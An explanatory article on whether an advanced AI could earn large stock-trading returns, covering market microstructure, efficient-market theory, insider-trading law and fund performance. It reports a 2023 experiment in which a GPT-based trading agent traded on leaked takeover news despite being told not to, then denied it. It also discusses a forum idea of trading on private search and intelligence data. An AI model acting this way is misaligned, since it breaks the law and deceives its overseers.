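# Can an advanced AI profit from stock trading, and what limits its gains?

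## What it means to beat the stock market

An investor beats the stock market by earning more than the market returned over the same period, after allowing for risk. Commenters on the forum LessWrong discussed whether an advanced AI could do that, and with how much money, in response to *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over The World*, a short story that the user johnswentworth posted on 6 July 2021. One commenter thought that an artificial general intelligence, an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, "could potentially make 2% per day" by anticipating other traders' moves. Another wrote that the market has "exhaustible gradients": an AI that buys underpriced shares pushes their price up, which uses up the opportunity.

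A gain of 2% a day would multiply a stake about 147 times over a year of 252 trading days. By comparison, professional investors argue over one or two percent a year. To judge either commenter, a reader needs to know something about how shares are priced and which gains count as beating the market.

### How an order book sets a price

A share is a slice of ownership in a company, and much of the trading in shares happens on electronic exchanges. For each share the exchange keeps an order book, a running list of offers to buy and offers to sell, each with a price and a quantity. A small invented one might look like this:

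| Offers to buy | Offers to sell |
| --- | --- |
| 300 shares at $9.98 | 200 shares at $10.02 |
| 500 shares at $9.97 | 400 shares at $10.05 |
| 1,000 shares at $9.95 | 1,000 shares at $10.10 |

The best offer to buy, $9.98, is the bid. The best offer to sell, $10.02, is the ask, and the four-cent difference is the bid-ask spread. A trade happens when a buyer accepts the ask or a seller accepts the bid. The "share price" on a news site is usually the price of the last trade. Traders measure small differences in basis points, or hundredths of one percent, so a four-cent spread on a $10 share is about 40 basis points. That is wide compared with the spread for a large company, which is often only a few basis points.

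Now suppose a trader wants to buy 1,000 shares at once. The order takes 200 shares at $10.02, then 400 at $10.05, then 400 of the shares offered at $10.10, for an average of about $10.06. The cheapest remaining offer is $10.10, eight cents higher than before. A price movement against the trader caused by the trader's own order is called price impact. If the trader then sold all 1,000 shares back into the same book, the sale would bring in $9,969, nearly 1% less than the $10,064 paid, even with no news about the company.

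Many of the offers in a real order book come from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices. Their main risk is trading with someone who knows more than they do. When they suspect this is happening, or when a company publishes bad results, they cancel their offers and post new ones, so the price can jump before anyone trades.

An order moves the price less when more traders are ready to take the opposite side, a condition economists call liquidity. Arnold Kling, an economist writing for Econlib about the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, describes a speculator who expects wheat to become expensive and wants to buy futures, which are contracts for later delivery. In a market with little liquidity, the price shoots up and eliminates the profit before the speculator has bought enough. In a liquid market, short-term traders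 notice that the price has departed from its past patterns and sell, which limits the rise. Kling adds that a large buyer will often spread purchases over several days to disguise them. An AI with a good forecast would need the same precautions, because its orders would move the price just as anyone else's do.

A trader can profit by buying a stock only if its price is too low. To profit from a price that is too high, a trader sells short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and later buying the same number back to return. If the trader shorts 100 shares at $50 and the price falls to $40, the trader receives $5,000 from the sale and pays $4,000 to buy the shares back, making $1,000 minus a borrowing fee and any dividends owed to the lender. If the price instead rises to $120, the trader loses $7,000. A short seller's potential loss is unlimited, while a buyer can lose no more than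 the purchase price, and the broker will ask the short seller for more collateral as the loss grows.

Short selling also lets a trader bet that one company will do better than another, with little exposure to the rest of the market or the industry. Suppose a trader buys $100 of shares in one carmaker and shorts $100 of shares in another. If both shares fall by 20%, the $20 loss on the first cancels the $20 gain on the second, so the profit depends on which company's shares do better. An AI that had read everything about both companies might do well at such narrow forecasts.

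### Alpha, exposure and the Sharpe ratio

Suppose a portfolio rises 15% in a year when the market rises 12% and cash in the bank earns 4%. The portfolio returned three points more than the market, but part of that lead may have required no skill, because some portfolios swing more than the market does. Exposure, or beta, measures how far a portfolio's return moves with the market's. If a portfolio has a beta of 1.2, its return is, on average, 12 points higher when the market's return is 10 points higher.

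Anyone can get a beta of 1.2 without making a single forecast. An investor with $100 borrows $20 at the cash rate of 4% and puts $120 into an index fund, a fund that holds the whole market. The fund gains $14.40, the interest costs 80 cents, and the investor has made 13.6%. That is the fair comparison for the manager's 15%, and the difference is the alpha:

alpha = portfolio return − [cash + beta × (market return − cash)]

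= 15 − [4 + 1.2 × (12 − 4)] = 1.4 points

So 1.6 points of the apparent three-point lead came from exposure and 1.4 from something else. By the same arithmetic, a manager can lose more than the market and still have a positive alpha. If the market had fallen 12%, the borrowed index position would have lost 15.2%, and a manager who lost 14% would have had an alpha of 1.2 points.

Under the full definition, alpha also excludes returns from a portfolio's exposure to well-known styles, such as buying fast-growing companies, or buying shares that have recently risen and shorting those that have fallen (momentum). The example assumes for now that the portfolio had no such exposure.

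The Sharpe ratio accounts for how much returns vary, which alpha leaves out. It divides the return above cash by the standard deviation of that return, called its volatility. If the portfolio's volatility was 20% a year, its Sharpe ratio was (15 − 4) / 20 = 0.55. A market with a volatility of 16% would have had a ratio of (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5. Borrowing to double the position doubles both the return above cash and the volatility, so the ratio doesn't change, which makes it harder to inflate than a raw return. However, the ratio can miss the risk of rare disasters. A trader who sells insurance against crashes collects steady premiums and has an excellent Sharpe ratio until a crash happens.

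With these numbers, a small alpha is also hard to tell from luck. A beta of 1.2 in a market with 16% volatility accounts for 19.2 points of the portfolio's 20% volatility. Because variances add and volatilities do not, the remaining noise is 5.6 points a year, against an alpha of 1.4. It would take 64 years of such results to rule out chance by the usual statistical standard, an average two standard errors from zero. Kling describes the problem as a coin-flipping tournament in which only those who flip heads advance. If 10,000 people enter, about ten will flip heads ten times in a row by luck alone.

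A trader who places many bets can meet this standard sooner. Kling reports that some of Renaissance's statisticians described bets that worked between 50% and 51% of the time after costs. At 50.5%, with wins and losses of equal size, a trader would need about 40,000 bets to meet the standard that took the other manager 64 years, and a computer can place that many in weeks. But the bets have to be independent, and 40,000 purchases of technology shares in one good month are closer to a single bet.

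Until a trade's outcome is known, a trader has only an edge, which is the trade's expected alpha before costs. In the order book above, a trader who must buy at the ask and later sell at the bid pays 40 basis points for the round trip, so an edge of 30 basis points is too small to profit from. Many forecasts are correct but have too small an edge to cover trading costs.

All shareholders together earn the market's return before costs, so when one investor earns alpha, others must fall short of the market. Kling argues that most of them accept this because they are in the market for something else. Savers in index funds share in the growth of business, and farmers and bakers profit from wheat and bread. On average, they give up a little to traders. These small amounts add up to a large sum for an AI trader to pursue, but many firms already profit from them.

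### The three forms of the efficient market hypothesis

The main theoretical reason to doubt that anyone can reliably earn alpha is the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information. Its classic statement is a 1970 survey by the economist Eugene Fama. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that when there is a sign of high future value that prices have missed, competing traders buy on it and bid the price up until it fully reflects the sign. "Efficient" here means only that prices reflect information, not that markets are fair, calm, or good for society.

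The efficient market hypothesis rules out alpha, but it still allows shares to earn a return for bearing risk. Steven Jones and Jeffry Netter point out in Econlib's economics encyclopedia that investors who dislike risk need to expect some price rise as compensation for holding shares.

Fama separated three forms by the information in question:

- **Weak form.** Prices already reflect past prices and other market data such as trading volume. No trader can profit predictably by searching charts for patterns, and this includes a trader with a very large computer.
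- **Semi-strong form.** Prices reflect all public information, including company accounts, economic forecasts and announcements. Reading every filing on the day it appears would earn no alpha either.
- **Strong form.** Prices reflect private information too, so that even a director who knows of an unannounced merger could expect no extra profit.

Hardly anyone claims the strong form is literally true, and Fama wrote that he did not expect the model to describe reality exactly. The semi-strong form matters most for an AI, since an AI can lawfully read public text and data in bulk. In *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics* (2003), Malkiel recalled that a generation earlier, academic financial economists had widely accepted that markets were extremely efficient in reflecting information about individual shares and the market as a whole.

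This scheme has a gap when applied to AI. Barucca and Morone (2025), in *How low-cost AI universal approximators reshape market efficiency*, observe that it sorts markets by what traders know and ignores how well they can use it. Two traders may have the same thousand pages of accounts, but only one may see what the pages imply for next year's profits. Barucca and Morone therefore describe a market in which everyone has the same information, but only some traders can work out the true probabilities and the best strategy given those probabilities. Such a market can be inefficient even though no information is hidden, and the more capable traders should profit. An AI that reasons better than its rivals would make its money this way. The commenter who expected 2% a day was counting on this sort of advantage, plus more data.

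Barucca and Morone also distinguish two often confused meanings of "prices reflect information". One is that nobody can predict price changes. The other is that the price matches the company's fundamental value, roughly what its future profits are worth today. The first can hold without the second. A share can trade at twice its fundamental value even though nobody can predict whether it will fall this month or in four years. Traders earn money from predictable changes, so an AI that was excellent at valuing companies might still struggle to profit from much of what it knows.

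### The joint hypothesis problem

Testing the hypothesis involves measuring a strategy's alpha and checking whether it is above zero, which requires deciding what a fair return would have been. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of a company that has just far exceeded its earnings target. Without a model of how the market ought to set prices, one cannot say whether the share price should double or triple, or whether the market got it wrong. Every test of efficiency is therefore also a test of such a model. If the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be mistaken, and one cannot tell which from the data. Economists call this the joint hypothesis problem.

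The portfolio's alpha of 1.4 points depends on the model used to calculate it. That figure came from the Capital Asset Pricing Model, in which investors earn extra return only for exposure to the market. Suppose the portfolio also had an exposure of 0.3 to momentum, and momentum earned 5% that year. Momentum would then account for 1.5 points of the return, and the alpha would drop from 1.4 to −0.1. Whether the manager found anything would depend on why momentum earns a return. The return could be fair compensation for a risk that the simpler model leaves out, or it could come from a mistake that other investors keep making. An AI that rediscovered momentum by training on decades of prices would look skilled under the Capital Asset Pricing Model but ordinary under a model that includes momentum.

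Predictable returns do not prove that a market is inefficient, either. The Capital Spectator's *Fama, Market Efficiency, and the Latest Recap* quotes Fama recalling that much early research looked for autocorrelation, a link between one period's returns and the next, and took any such link as evidence against efficiency. That inference holds only if the return investors demand for owning shares is constant or varies without a pattern, and Fama thinks both are unlikely. If investors demand higher returns in recessions, when they are worried about their jobs, returns after a slump will tend to be high and somewhat predictable even if shares are priced correctly. Fama concludes that market efficiency cannot be tested by itself.

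Barucca and Morone try to get round this problem by building on a 2012 definition by Jarrow and Larsson, under which a market is efficient if its prices could be the equilibrium prices of some economy. Efficiency can then be disproved without choosing a particular pricing model, by finding either an arbitrage, meaning a riskless profit from nothing, or a strategy that dominates the market portfolio, meaning it never does worse and sometimes does better. This is a strict standard, since a strategy that beats the market in nine years out of ten and trails it in the tenth does not meet it.

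In practice, the joint hypothesis problem matters most for small alphas. An alpha of one or two percentage points a year could easily be a reward for some risk that nobody has identified yet, and much of the academic dispute concerns alphas of about that size. No sensible model of risk could explain a return of 2% a day, which compounds to 147 times the original stake in a year, so if an AI earned that for long with real money, the choice of model would not matter.

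### Where the views of an AI trader divide

The most optimistic view is that an AI that reads more and reasons better than everyone else would keep finding new mispricings as it used up the old ones, and its gains could become very large. Sceptics expect it to gain almost nothing, because well-funded firms already compete for the same information and leave few mispricings for a newcomer to find. Others think the gains would be real but run out, since each purchase moves the price and the same strategy earns a lower percentage return on a billion dollars than on a million. The disagreement is largely about the evidence on how predictable returns are, what AI traders and machine-driven firms have earned so far, whether an advantage survives once rivals copy it, and whether a trader with a correct forecast can finance the position until it pays off.

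## The case that a highly capable AI could earn very large returns

Optimists who expect gains like 2% a day need to explain why an AI would do so much better than professional investors with large research budgets. Their explanation starts from the definition of an efficient market.

### Efficiency relative to a trader

Suppose a drug company's shares trade at $50 while investors wait for the results of a trial. The price will go to $80 if the trial succeeds and to $40 if it fails. A trader who puts the chance of success at 25% expects an average price of 0.25 × $80 + 0.75 × $40 = $50. The price is certain to move, but this trader expects no profit from buying or shorting. Another trader, who understands the drug better, has good grounds to put the chance at 40%. This trader expects an average price of $56, a 12% return on buying at $50.

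The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that market efficiency is relative to the trader. A market is efficient relative to a trader who cannot predict the average direction of its price changes. He thinks stock markets are efficient relative to almost everyone, except possibly the best hedge fund managers, but says no economist claims they are efficient relative to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the market to advanced aliens who estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Their estimate will be wrong, but no human could say whether it is too high or too low, because the aliens would already have made any correction a human could think of. Most people are in that position when they look at a share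 price. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, says that anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% monthly moves in S&P 500 companies is mistaken. The optimists expect an AI to be capable enough to find errors in prices that the market has missed.

Some traders find very large returns plausible. Alexei Andreev, co-founder of the cryptocurrency fund Temple Capital, said in a 2020 talk that a superintelligent AI would outperform most human traders even if it saw only public prices. He pointed out that funds improve their systems every day, so yesterday's prices must have lacked some information that today's reflect. However, outperforming most human traders is a low bar, and Andreev added that it is much easier to make $1,000 than $10 billion.

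*A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) defines a market as efficient with respect to some amount of memory or computing time if no strategy limited to that amount can make a profit. In the simplest case of one of the paper's proofs, a price moves up or down by one unit a day. Two days out of three, the direction is a coin flip. On the third day, the price rises if the previous two moves matched and falls if they differed. A strategy that remembers only one day's move can't predict any move better than chance, but a strategy that remembers two days' moves gets every third move right. The proof constructs such a market for any length of memory, so a trader can make a steady profit from prices that look completely random to a trader with slightly less memory.

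In the same model, each strategy's trades change the price pattern. In some markets, after a short-memory strategy has traded as well as it can, a long-memory strategy can earn more than it could have in the original market. So an AI might earn more in a market full of simpler trading programs than in one without them. But the strategies in the model pay no trading costs, and they take turns instead of trading at the same time.

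Weinberger (2026), in *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis*, agrees that a message can look random to a simple machine and be readable to a more powerful one, but finds a trade-off between how much information a machine extracts and how long it takes. Weinberger also proves that processing the order-routing systems of major brokers, which split a client's order among exchanges, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. Even an AI with enormous hardware might therefore find some market behaviour too slow to compute.

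One critic on LessWrong objects to calling such a market efficient. Under the traditional definition, prices in an efficient market reflect available information, regardless of who is looking. If a superintelligence could have used past prices alone to earn far more than a fair return on one large company's shares between 2010 and 2020, then the share price did not reflect the information in past prices, and even the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis would be false.

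Both sides of this dispute expect ordinary investors to fail and a superintelligence to succeed, but the definition of efficiency affects which evidence is relevant. Studies in which human fund managers fail to beat the market support efficiency relative to those managers. They would rule out large profits for an AI only if the traditional definition held without qualification. However, nobody has observed a superintelligence earning those returns, and the critic assumes that the data of the time contained strong clues about later prices. If most price changes come from events that nothing in the data foreshadowed, even a perfect reasoner could predict little.

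### Mispricings that nobody can trade on

Yudkowsky also distinguishes an inefficient price from an exploitable one. His example is a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only rise, and some hedge fund managers who expect the local oil business to collapse. The buyers bid against each other until half of them give up. The managers may be right that prices will fall, but they can't short a house, because there is no identical one to buy back later. So they can't profit from their forecast or bring the price down. An underpriced house would sell quickly, because any of the managers could buy it.

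Fees and betting limits can also keep a mispricing from being corrected. At one point in 2016, a contract paying a dollar if Hillary Clinton won the US presidency cost 60 cents on the American betting site PredictIt, while a similar contract on Donald Trump cost 20 cents on the international exchange Betfair. Buying both would have returned a dollar for 80 cents if either candidate won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and allowed only $850 per contract, so nobody could bet enough to close the gap.

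An AI that could forecast house prices or elections very well would face the same obstacles. Shares in large companies suit it better, since a trader can usually buy or short them easily and in large amounts. But other traders can do the same, and they will already have corrected the mispricings they can see, so the AI would have to find ones they can't see.

### Joining data that nobody joins now

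One way to do that is to combine information that other traders hold only in pieces, if at all. A commenter on *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over The World* argued that the efficient market hypothesis covers only the opportunities that current tools can exploit. An AI with data from Google, Facebook or the US National Security Agency could work out who was in a drug trial and how they were faring, then trade before the company announced the result. Searches, messages and pharmacy visits from several hundred participants might be worth a great deal to a trader, even though one participant's search for a side effect is worth nothing. In the example above, an AI that became 90% sure of success would expect a price of $76, an edge of 52%.

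The inference would be harder than the commenter suggests. In many trials, participants don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and the result depends on comparing the two groups. An AI would have to guess who was in which group from the same patchy data.

Investors already use milder versions of this method. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, give two examples. Investors estimate supermarkets' annual sales from satellite photographs of their car parks, and the AI company Dataminr reportedly picked up the Volkswagen emissions scandal from Twitter messages three days before the market reacted. Vendors sell much of this data to anyone who will pay, so an AI's advantage would have to come from connections that other buyers miss.

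### Which inferences the law allows

The drug-trial scheme, as the commenter described it, would probably be illegal in Europe. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), forbids trading on inside information, which it defines as precise, non-public information about a company or its securities that would probably affect prices significantly if it came out. An AI's private conclusion that a trial had succeeded could fit that definition. However, the regulation's preamble says that research and estimates based on publicly available data should not count as inside information merely because they are private.

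What an AI may lawfully trade on therefore depends largely on what "publicly available" means. Poelzig and Dittrich adopt a test from the British regulator's handbook, which asks whether members of the public could obtain the data without infringing anyone's rights of privacy, property or confidentiality. The handbook's example is a train passenger who sees a factory on fire and phones a broker to sell shares in its owner. Data can pass this test even if only a few rich firms can afford to collect and process it. On this reading, an AI could trade on what trial participants post in open forums but not on private search logs or hospital records.

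American law does not require traders to have equal access to information. Axelrod and Engelmyer explain in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* that the government must prove that a defendant traded on material nonpublic information, meaning nonpublic information important to a reasonable investor, in violation of a duty of trust. Under the misappropriation theory, the trader can owe this duty to whoever supplied the information, even if that is not the company whose shares the trader buys. An employee who secretly fed an employer's confidential search logs to a trading program could be liable under this theory.

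Recent cases have applied the law more broadly, which matters for an AI good at finding connections. Brattle's *Shadow Trading* (2025) covers the case of Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. Panuwat learned of the company's coming takeover and bought options on a different drug company whose shares were likely to rise on the news. In 2024 a jury found for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Using government secrets, such as the NSA data the commenter suggested, also carries risks. New York Law Journal's *What Van Dyke Does and Does Not Tell Us* discusses the April 2026 indictment of a US soldier accused of betting online on a secret raid and collecting about twelve times the stake.

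US law still allows analysts to build a case from public information and nonpublic details that are unimportant on their own, an approach lawyers call the mosaic theory. Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026) says the theory remains important for AI-enabled research and lists card-spending and app-usage data among the details that could be used. Much of what optimists hope for could be legal under this theory, because an AI that linked thousands of individually unimportant facts would be doing an analyst's ordinary work on a much larger scale.

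The law is less clear when an AI takes in inside information that no human has noticed. EU law presumes that a person who trades while possessing inside information has used it. Poelzig and Dittrich argue that because an AI is not a legal person, its user should count as possessing any inside information the AI took as input. The user could then avoid liability only by proving that the information made no difference, which is almost impossible when nobody can trace the model's reasoning. Arguing from existing rules for companies, they propose a defence for users who took reasonable technical steps to keep inside information out, but this defence is not yet established.

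American courts disagree about whether a trader must have used inside information or only known it while trading, and the Supreme Court has not ruled. Skadden suggests that the SEC might look for intent among the people around a model by asking who approved the data, who knew what it contained, and who checked the output. That works less well for a model that trained on confidential documents months earlier because, as the law firm Gesmer points out, models keep no record of which documents influenced an answer. Anderson (2026), in *SEC Virtu Deal Previews Risks Of Nonpublic Info In AI Models*, calls the question of inside information held in a model "still largely untouched by doctrine".

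Telling an AI to obey the law may not stop it from trading illegally. Poelzig and Dittrich recount a 2023 laboratory experiment in which researchers told a GPT-based trading agent that insider trading was forbidden, then leaked news of a takeover to it. The agent bought shares in the target and denied using inside information when the researchers asked about the trade. In real markets, such trades can attract regulators' attention. Freshfields' *From Patterns to Proof* (2026) describes an SEC case against 21 people that the agency built with data analytics and pattern recognition. An AI that kept buying drug companies' shares shortly before good news would leave the sort of pattern that investigators use these methods to find.

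### More copies and better reasoning

Someone in the same LessWrong discussion also argued that an AI could double its capacity by running on twice as much hardware, whereas a hedge fund has a limited number of analysts. An opponent replied that intelligence has diminishing returns, so doubling it would not double the profits. The response was that capacity is different from intelligence. Two funds with ten employees each are no more intelligent than one such fund, but they have twice the capacity and together get about twice the results.

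Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careful study of one company has a 1-in-50 chance each year of finding a mispricing worth $2 million after costs. A fund that can study 300 companies would expect six finds and $12 million a year, while an AI that can study 5,000 would expect 100 finds and $200 million. Sending a second copy through the same documents adds little, so the gains level off once the AI has covered every company. After that, it needs better reasoning to find what its earlier copies missed. One commenter noted that some problems can be solved by anyone with enough time, but others require holding many facts in mind at once, and more time does not remove the errors. The commenter put forecasting world events in the second group, and forecasting company profits probably belongs there too.

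Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio of *n* equally risky bets, each with a Sharpe ratio of *s* and a correlation of *ρ* with every other bet, is

portfolio Sharpe ratio = s × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If each bet has a ratio of 0.1 and the bets are independent, 300 of them give a ratio of 1.7 and 5,000 give 7.1, which would be exceptional. With a correlation of just 0.01, 300 bets give 0.87 and 5,000 give 0.99, so nearly all the benefit of the extra 4,700 companies disappears. If every copy of the AI misjudges how higher interest rates affect small companies, thousands of positions that looked separate will lose money together. A fund whose analysts disagree has some protection against this, and an AI would need a substitute.

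The optimists reply that an AI with better reasoning could also make less correlated bets. It could then keep finding underpriced shares until the whole market was about as efficient as the AI. The commenter thought the AI would probably account for much of the trading by then. This requires the AI to stay well ahead of its rivals throughout, and the commenter expected them to have little ability to imitate it.

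### Publishing research after selling short

Besides predicting prices, a trader can change them by sharing information. A commenter described funds that look for companies in financial trouble, bet against them, and then announce what they have found. Suppose an AI reads the accounts of every listed company and finds one whose reported sales don't fit its suppliers' figures. It shorts the shares at $40, publishes the evidence, and buys them back at $30 after readers have sold. If it hadn't published the evidence, it might have waited years for anyone else to notice the discrepancy.

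This may be the most realistic of the optimists' arguments, because the strategy relies on reading and cross-checking documents, which an AI can do in bulk. It still depends on readers believing the report, so a publisher without a track record would have to supply evidence they could check themselves. The number of companies with something to expose also limits how often the strategy can be used.

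The commenter suspected that some of these funds also used inside information, which would make their trades illegal regardless of what they published. The European Union's regulation treats spreading false or misleading information as manipulation, and this includes deliberately omitting important facts. In the preamble, the EU also objects to traders publishing opinions they do not hold. EU law requires anyone who takes a position, publishes an opinion and profits from its effect to disclose that position properly. American law also prohibits manipulation and material misstatements, but generally allows a short seller to publish honest research and disclose the bet. An AI could therefore legally profit from exposing a real fraud, but not from inventing one or placing sham orders to move the price.

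If an AI built a long record of accurate reports, European law might limit its trading ahead of new ones. The regulation's preamble says that acting on one's own trading plans is not use of inside information. But it also says that unpublished information may be inside information when the market routinely expects its publication, or when it contains a recognised commentator's views that may inform prices. The AI might well count as a recognised commentator, so how far it could trade before publishing its own reports is open to argument.

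### What 2% a day would require

None of these arguments produces the figure of 2% a day, and the commenter who proposed it didn't derive it. A rough calculation gives some idea of how much skill it would take. If a trader predicts a share's direction correctly with probability *p*, and the accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the move, then

expected daily gain = (2p − 1) × average daily move

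A share with a volatility of 32% a year moves by about 1.6% on an average day, so a trader who always knew the next day's direction would earn only about 1.6% a day from it without borrowing. To earn 2% a day, the AI would have to borrow, trade several times a day, or pick shares that were about to move more than usual. If those shares moved 5% a day on average, it would need to predict their direction correctly 70% of the time.

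Much less skill would still be very profitable. An AI that was right 55% of the time about a typical share would earn 0.16% a day, or about 40% a year before compounding and costs. If buying and selling the share cost 0.05% in total, that would take nearly a third of the daily gain.

The case for very large returns is therefore strongest for a small account that trades often. In the original discussion, the commenter who replied to the 2% claim conceded that an AI could probably earn that kind of return with relatively little money, but said it would get much harder at scale. Another commenter went further, arguing that an AI that predicted short-term movements well enough could keep winning until other people became afraid to trade against it, first in options and then in almost everything. After that, it would make its money as a market maker does, by collecting a wide spread from everyone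 who still had to trade.

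## The case that competition leaves little to find

Sceptics think an AI would run short of profitable trades long before anyone became afraid to trade against it. This would happen if many rivals wanted the same profits and could buy similar tools, even if they were less intelligent than the AI.

### Why a predictable rise happens early

Suppose many traders learn on Monday that a share priced at $100 will be worth $110 on Friday. Each of them would pay as much as $109 for it, so they bid the price up to nearly $110 that same day. Anyone who buys later earns nothing from the forecast. If the price still moves before Friday, it must be because of something the traders didn't know on Monday, such as a lawsuit or a large new order.

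The economist Paul Samuelson gave a mathematical proof of this idea in 1965, five years before Fama's survey. If each day's price is the best forecast of the share's eventual value, given what traders know that day, then

E[tomorrow's price − today's price | today's information] = 0

A trader who expects to think tomorrow that a share is worth $112 should already think so today. The better traders forecast, the more prices will look like a series of random jumps, because prices already reflect what traders can predict. Expected alpha, the return beyond compensation for risk, is therefore zero, though shares still earn a return for bearing risk.

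### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

That argument assumes that traders will do the forecasting, but research costs money. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out that if prices reflected everything research could find, a trader could learn it from the price without doing the research. Everyone would then stop paying for research, prices would no longer reflect any of it, and research would be worth paying for again. Neither situation can last, so they proposed a model in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know.

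In the model, a share pays *u* = *θ* + *ε*. Each trader can pay *c* for research that reveals *θ*, but nobody can know *ε* in advance. Traders who skip the research see only the price. They know that informed buying pushes the price up, so they treat a high price as a sign that *θ* is high. But the number of shares for sale also varies at random, perhaps because some owners need cash, so a high price may only mean that few shares are for sale. This random variation hides some of what the informed traders know, but it hides less when more traders are informed, because their combined trades move the price more.

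Traders switch between doing research and skipping it until both choices are equally good. If every trader has the same risk aversion *a*, and cash earns nothing, that happens when

e^(ac) × √(Var(u | θ) / Var(u | price)) = 1

Here Var(u | θ) is the uncertainty about the payoff that remains after research, and Var(u | price) is the uncertainty for someone who sees only the price. Solving for the cost gives

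c = (1 / 2a) × ln(Var(u | price) / Var(u | θ))

The right-hand side is the most a trader would pay for the research, so in equilibrium the gain from information just covers its cost. The same condition determines how much the price reveals. If *n* is the variance of *θ* divided by the variance of *ε*, and *ρ*² is the share of the variation in *θ* that a trader can infer from the price, then

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

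Suppose AI cuts the cost of research by 90%. To use invented numbers, let *n* be 1, so that research can remove half of the uncertainty about the payoff, and let *ac* be 0.1 before the cut. At that original cost, the price reveals 78% of the variation in *θ*. After the cut, research is at first worth ten times what it costs, so more traders buy it. Their trading moves more of *θ* into the price, which lowers the value of knowing it until the gain from research equals the new cost. The price then reveals 98% of the variation. If a tenth of traders did the research before, about 37% do it now. Each gains a tenth as much before costs, and their combined gain is more than 60% lower.

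Better research doesn't raise the gain either. If an AI improved *n* without changing the cost, the price would reflect more of *θ*, but the gain would still equal *c*. In this model, an advanced trading AI that anyone can rent for $200 a month is worth $200 a month to each trader who rents it. If research becomes cheap enough for everyone to buy, traders hold the same beliefs and have almost no reason to trade with each other.

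### What language models make cheap

*The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis* (Simonian, 2026) applies the paradox to large language models, which read company filings and news for almost nothing per query. In this report for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, Simonian argues that checking whether a pattern is real is now the expensive step. A trader who tests 10,000 useless signals at the usual 5% significance level will find about 500 that seem to predict returns.

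Suppose 100 of the 10,000 signals are real, and the test detects 80 of them. It also passes 495 false ones, so only 14% of the apparent discoveries are real. A stricter test removes most of the false signals, but it takes much longer to confirm a small alpha. The manager with an alpha of 1.4 points needed 64 years of results to pass an ordinary test, and would need more than 300 years after a standard correction for 10,000 attempts.

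Simonian concludes that cheap analysis could make some prices less accurate, because traders who find the same false pattern will move prices together. Grossman and Stiglitz find that cheaper research makes prices more informative, but they assume that traders know exactly how *θ* relates to the payoff and so never mistake a coincidence for a signal. Under Simonian's assumptions, traders who check their signals carefully profit from those who don't, so an AI that was unusually good at checking might have many traders to profit from.

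Checking whether a strategy works would still take time. Developers keep updating their language models, so by the time one version has a long enough record to judge, a different version may be producing the signals. Simonian suggests that traders use frozen versions and limit themselves to strategies they can test before the next release. The report also expects the benefits to be uneven. Firms with exclusive data and fast trading systems could extend their lead, while everyone using a general-purpose model on public data would mostly be catching up with each other.

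### Who would lose to an AI

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) argues from arithmetic alone, without a theory of how traders behave. Passive investors hold every share in proportion to its market value, so they earn the market's return before costs. All other investors are active. Since the two groups together own the whole market, active investors as a group must also earn the market's return before costs, and less after paying for research and trading.

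Suppose the market returns 10% and active investors own 40% of it. If an AI that owns 1% of the market earns 30%, the other active investors earn 9.5% on average and may not notice. If the AI owned 10% of the market and still earned 30%, the others would earn only 3.3%. Many of them would switch to index funds, leaving the AI fewer investors to profit from. An AI that started with 1% of the market could not earn 2% a day for a year, because its money would multiply 147 times and exceed the value of the whole market.

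Sharpe notes that professional investors can beat the market as a group only if someone else, such as individuals trading for themselves, falls behind it. Passive investors lose nothing to skilled traders while they aren't trading, but when they buy or sell, they may have to trade with active managers, who charge for the service. Pedersen (2018) goes further in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*. He argues that even passive investors have to trade regularly, because companies issue and buy back shares and indexes add and drop members, so active investors can gain as a group.

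An AI could thus take money from amateurs, weaker professionals and index funds that have to trade.

### How active funds have done

Mutual fund records suggest that competition for this money is severe. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that 95% of US stock funds trailed the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, over the 20 years to the end of 2025. Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) found in *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* that 67% of funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025.

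The research firm Morningstar compares active funds with actual index funds, which also charge fees. Funds Society reports that 25% of active funds of all kinds survived and beat index funds over the ten years to June 2026. Funds that buy large, fast-growing American companies did worst. According to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*, 5% of these funds succeeded over ten years and less than 1% over twenty, by which time 66% had closed.

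The S&P figures depend partly on the method, which treats a fund that closes as a failure and gives a tiny fund the same weight as a huge one. Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue in a May 2026 draft paper, described by CXO Advisory, that this understates active funds' performance. They instead include a closed fund's returns up to the day it closed and weight each fund by its assets.

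Fees explain only part of the shortfall. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* found that 67% of institutional accounts that invest in large companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 even before fees. This is consistent with Sharpe's result, which concerns the average dollar rather than the typical account. If a few giant companies lead the market, most managers can trail it because they own too little of those companies.

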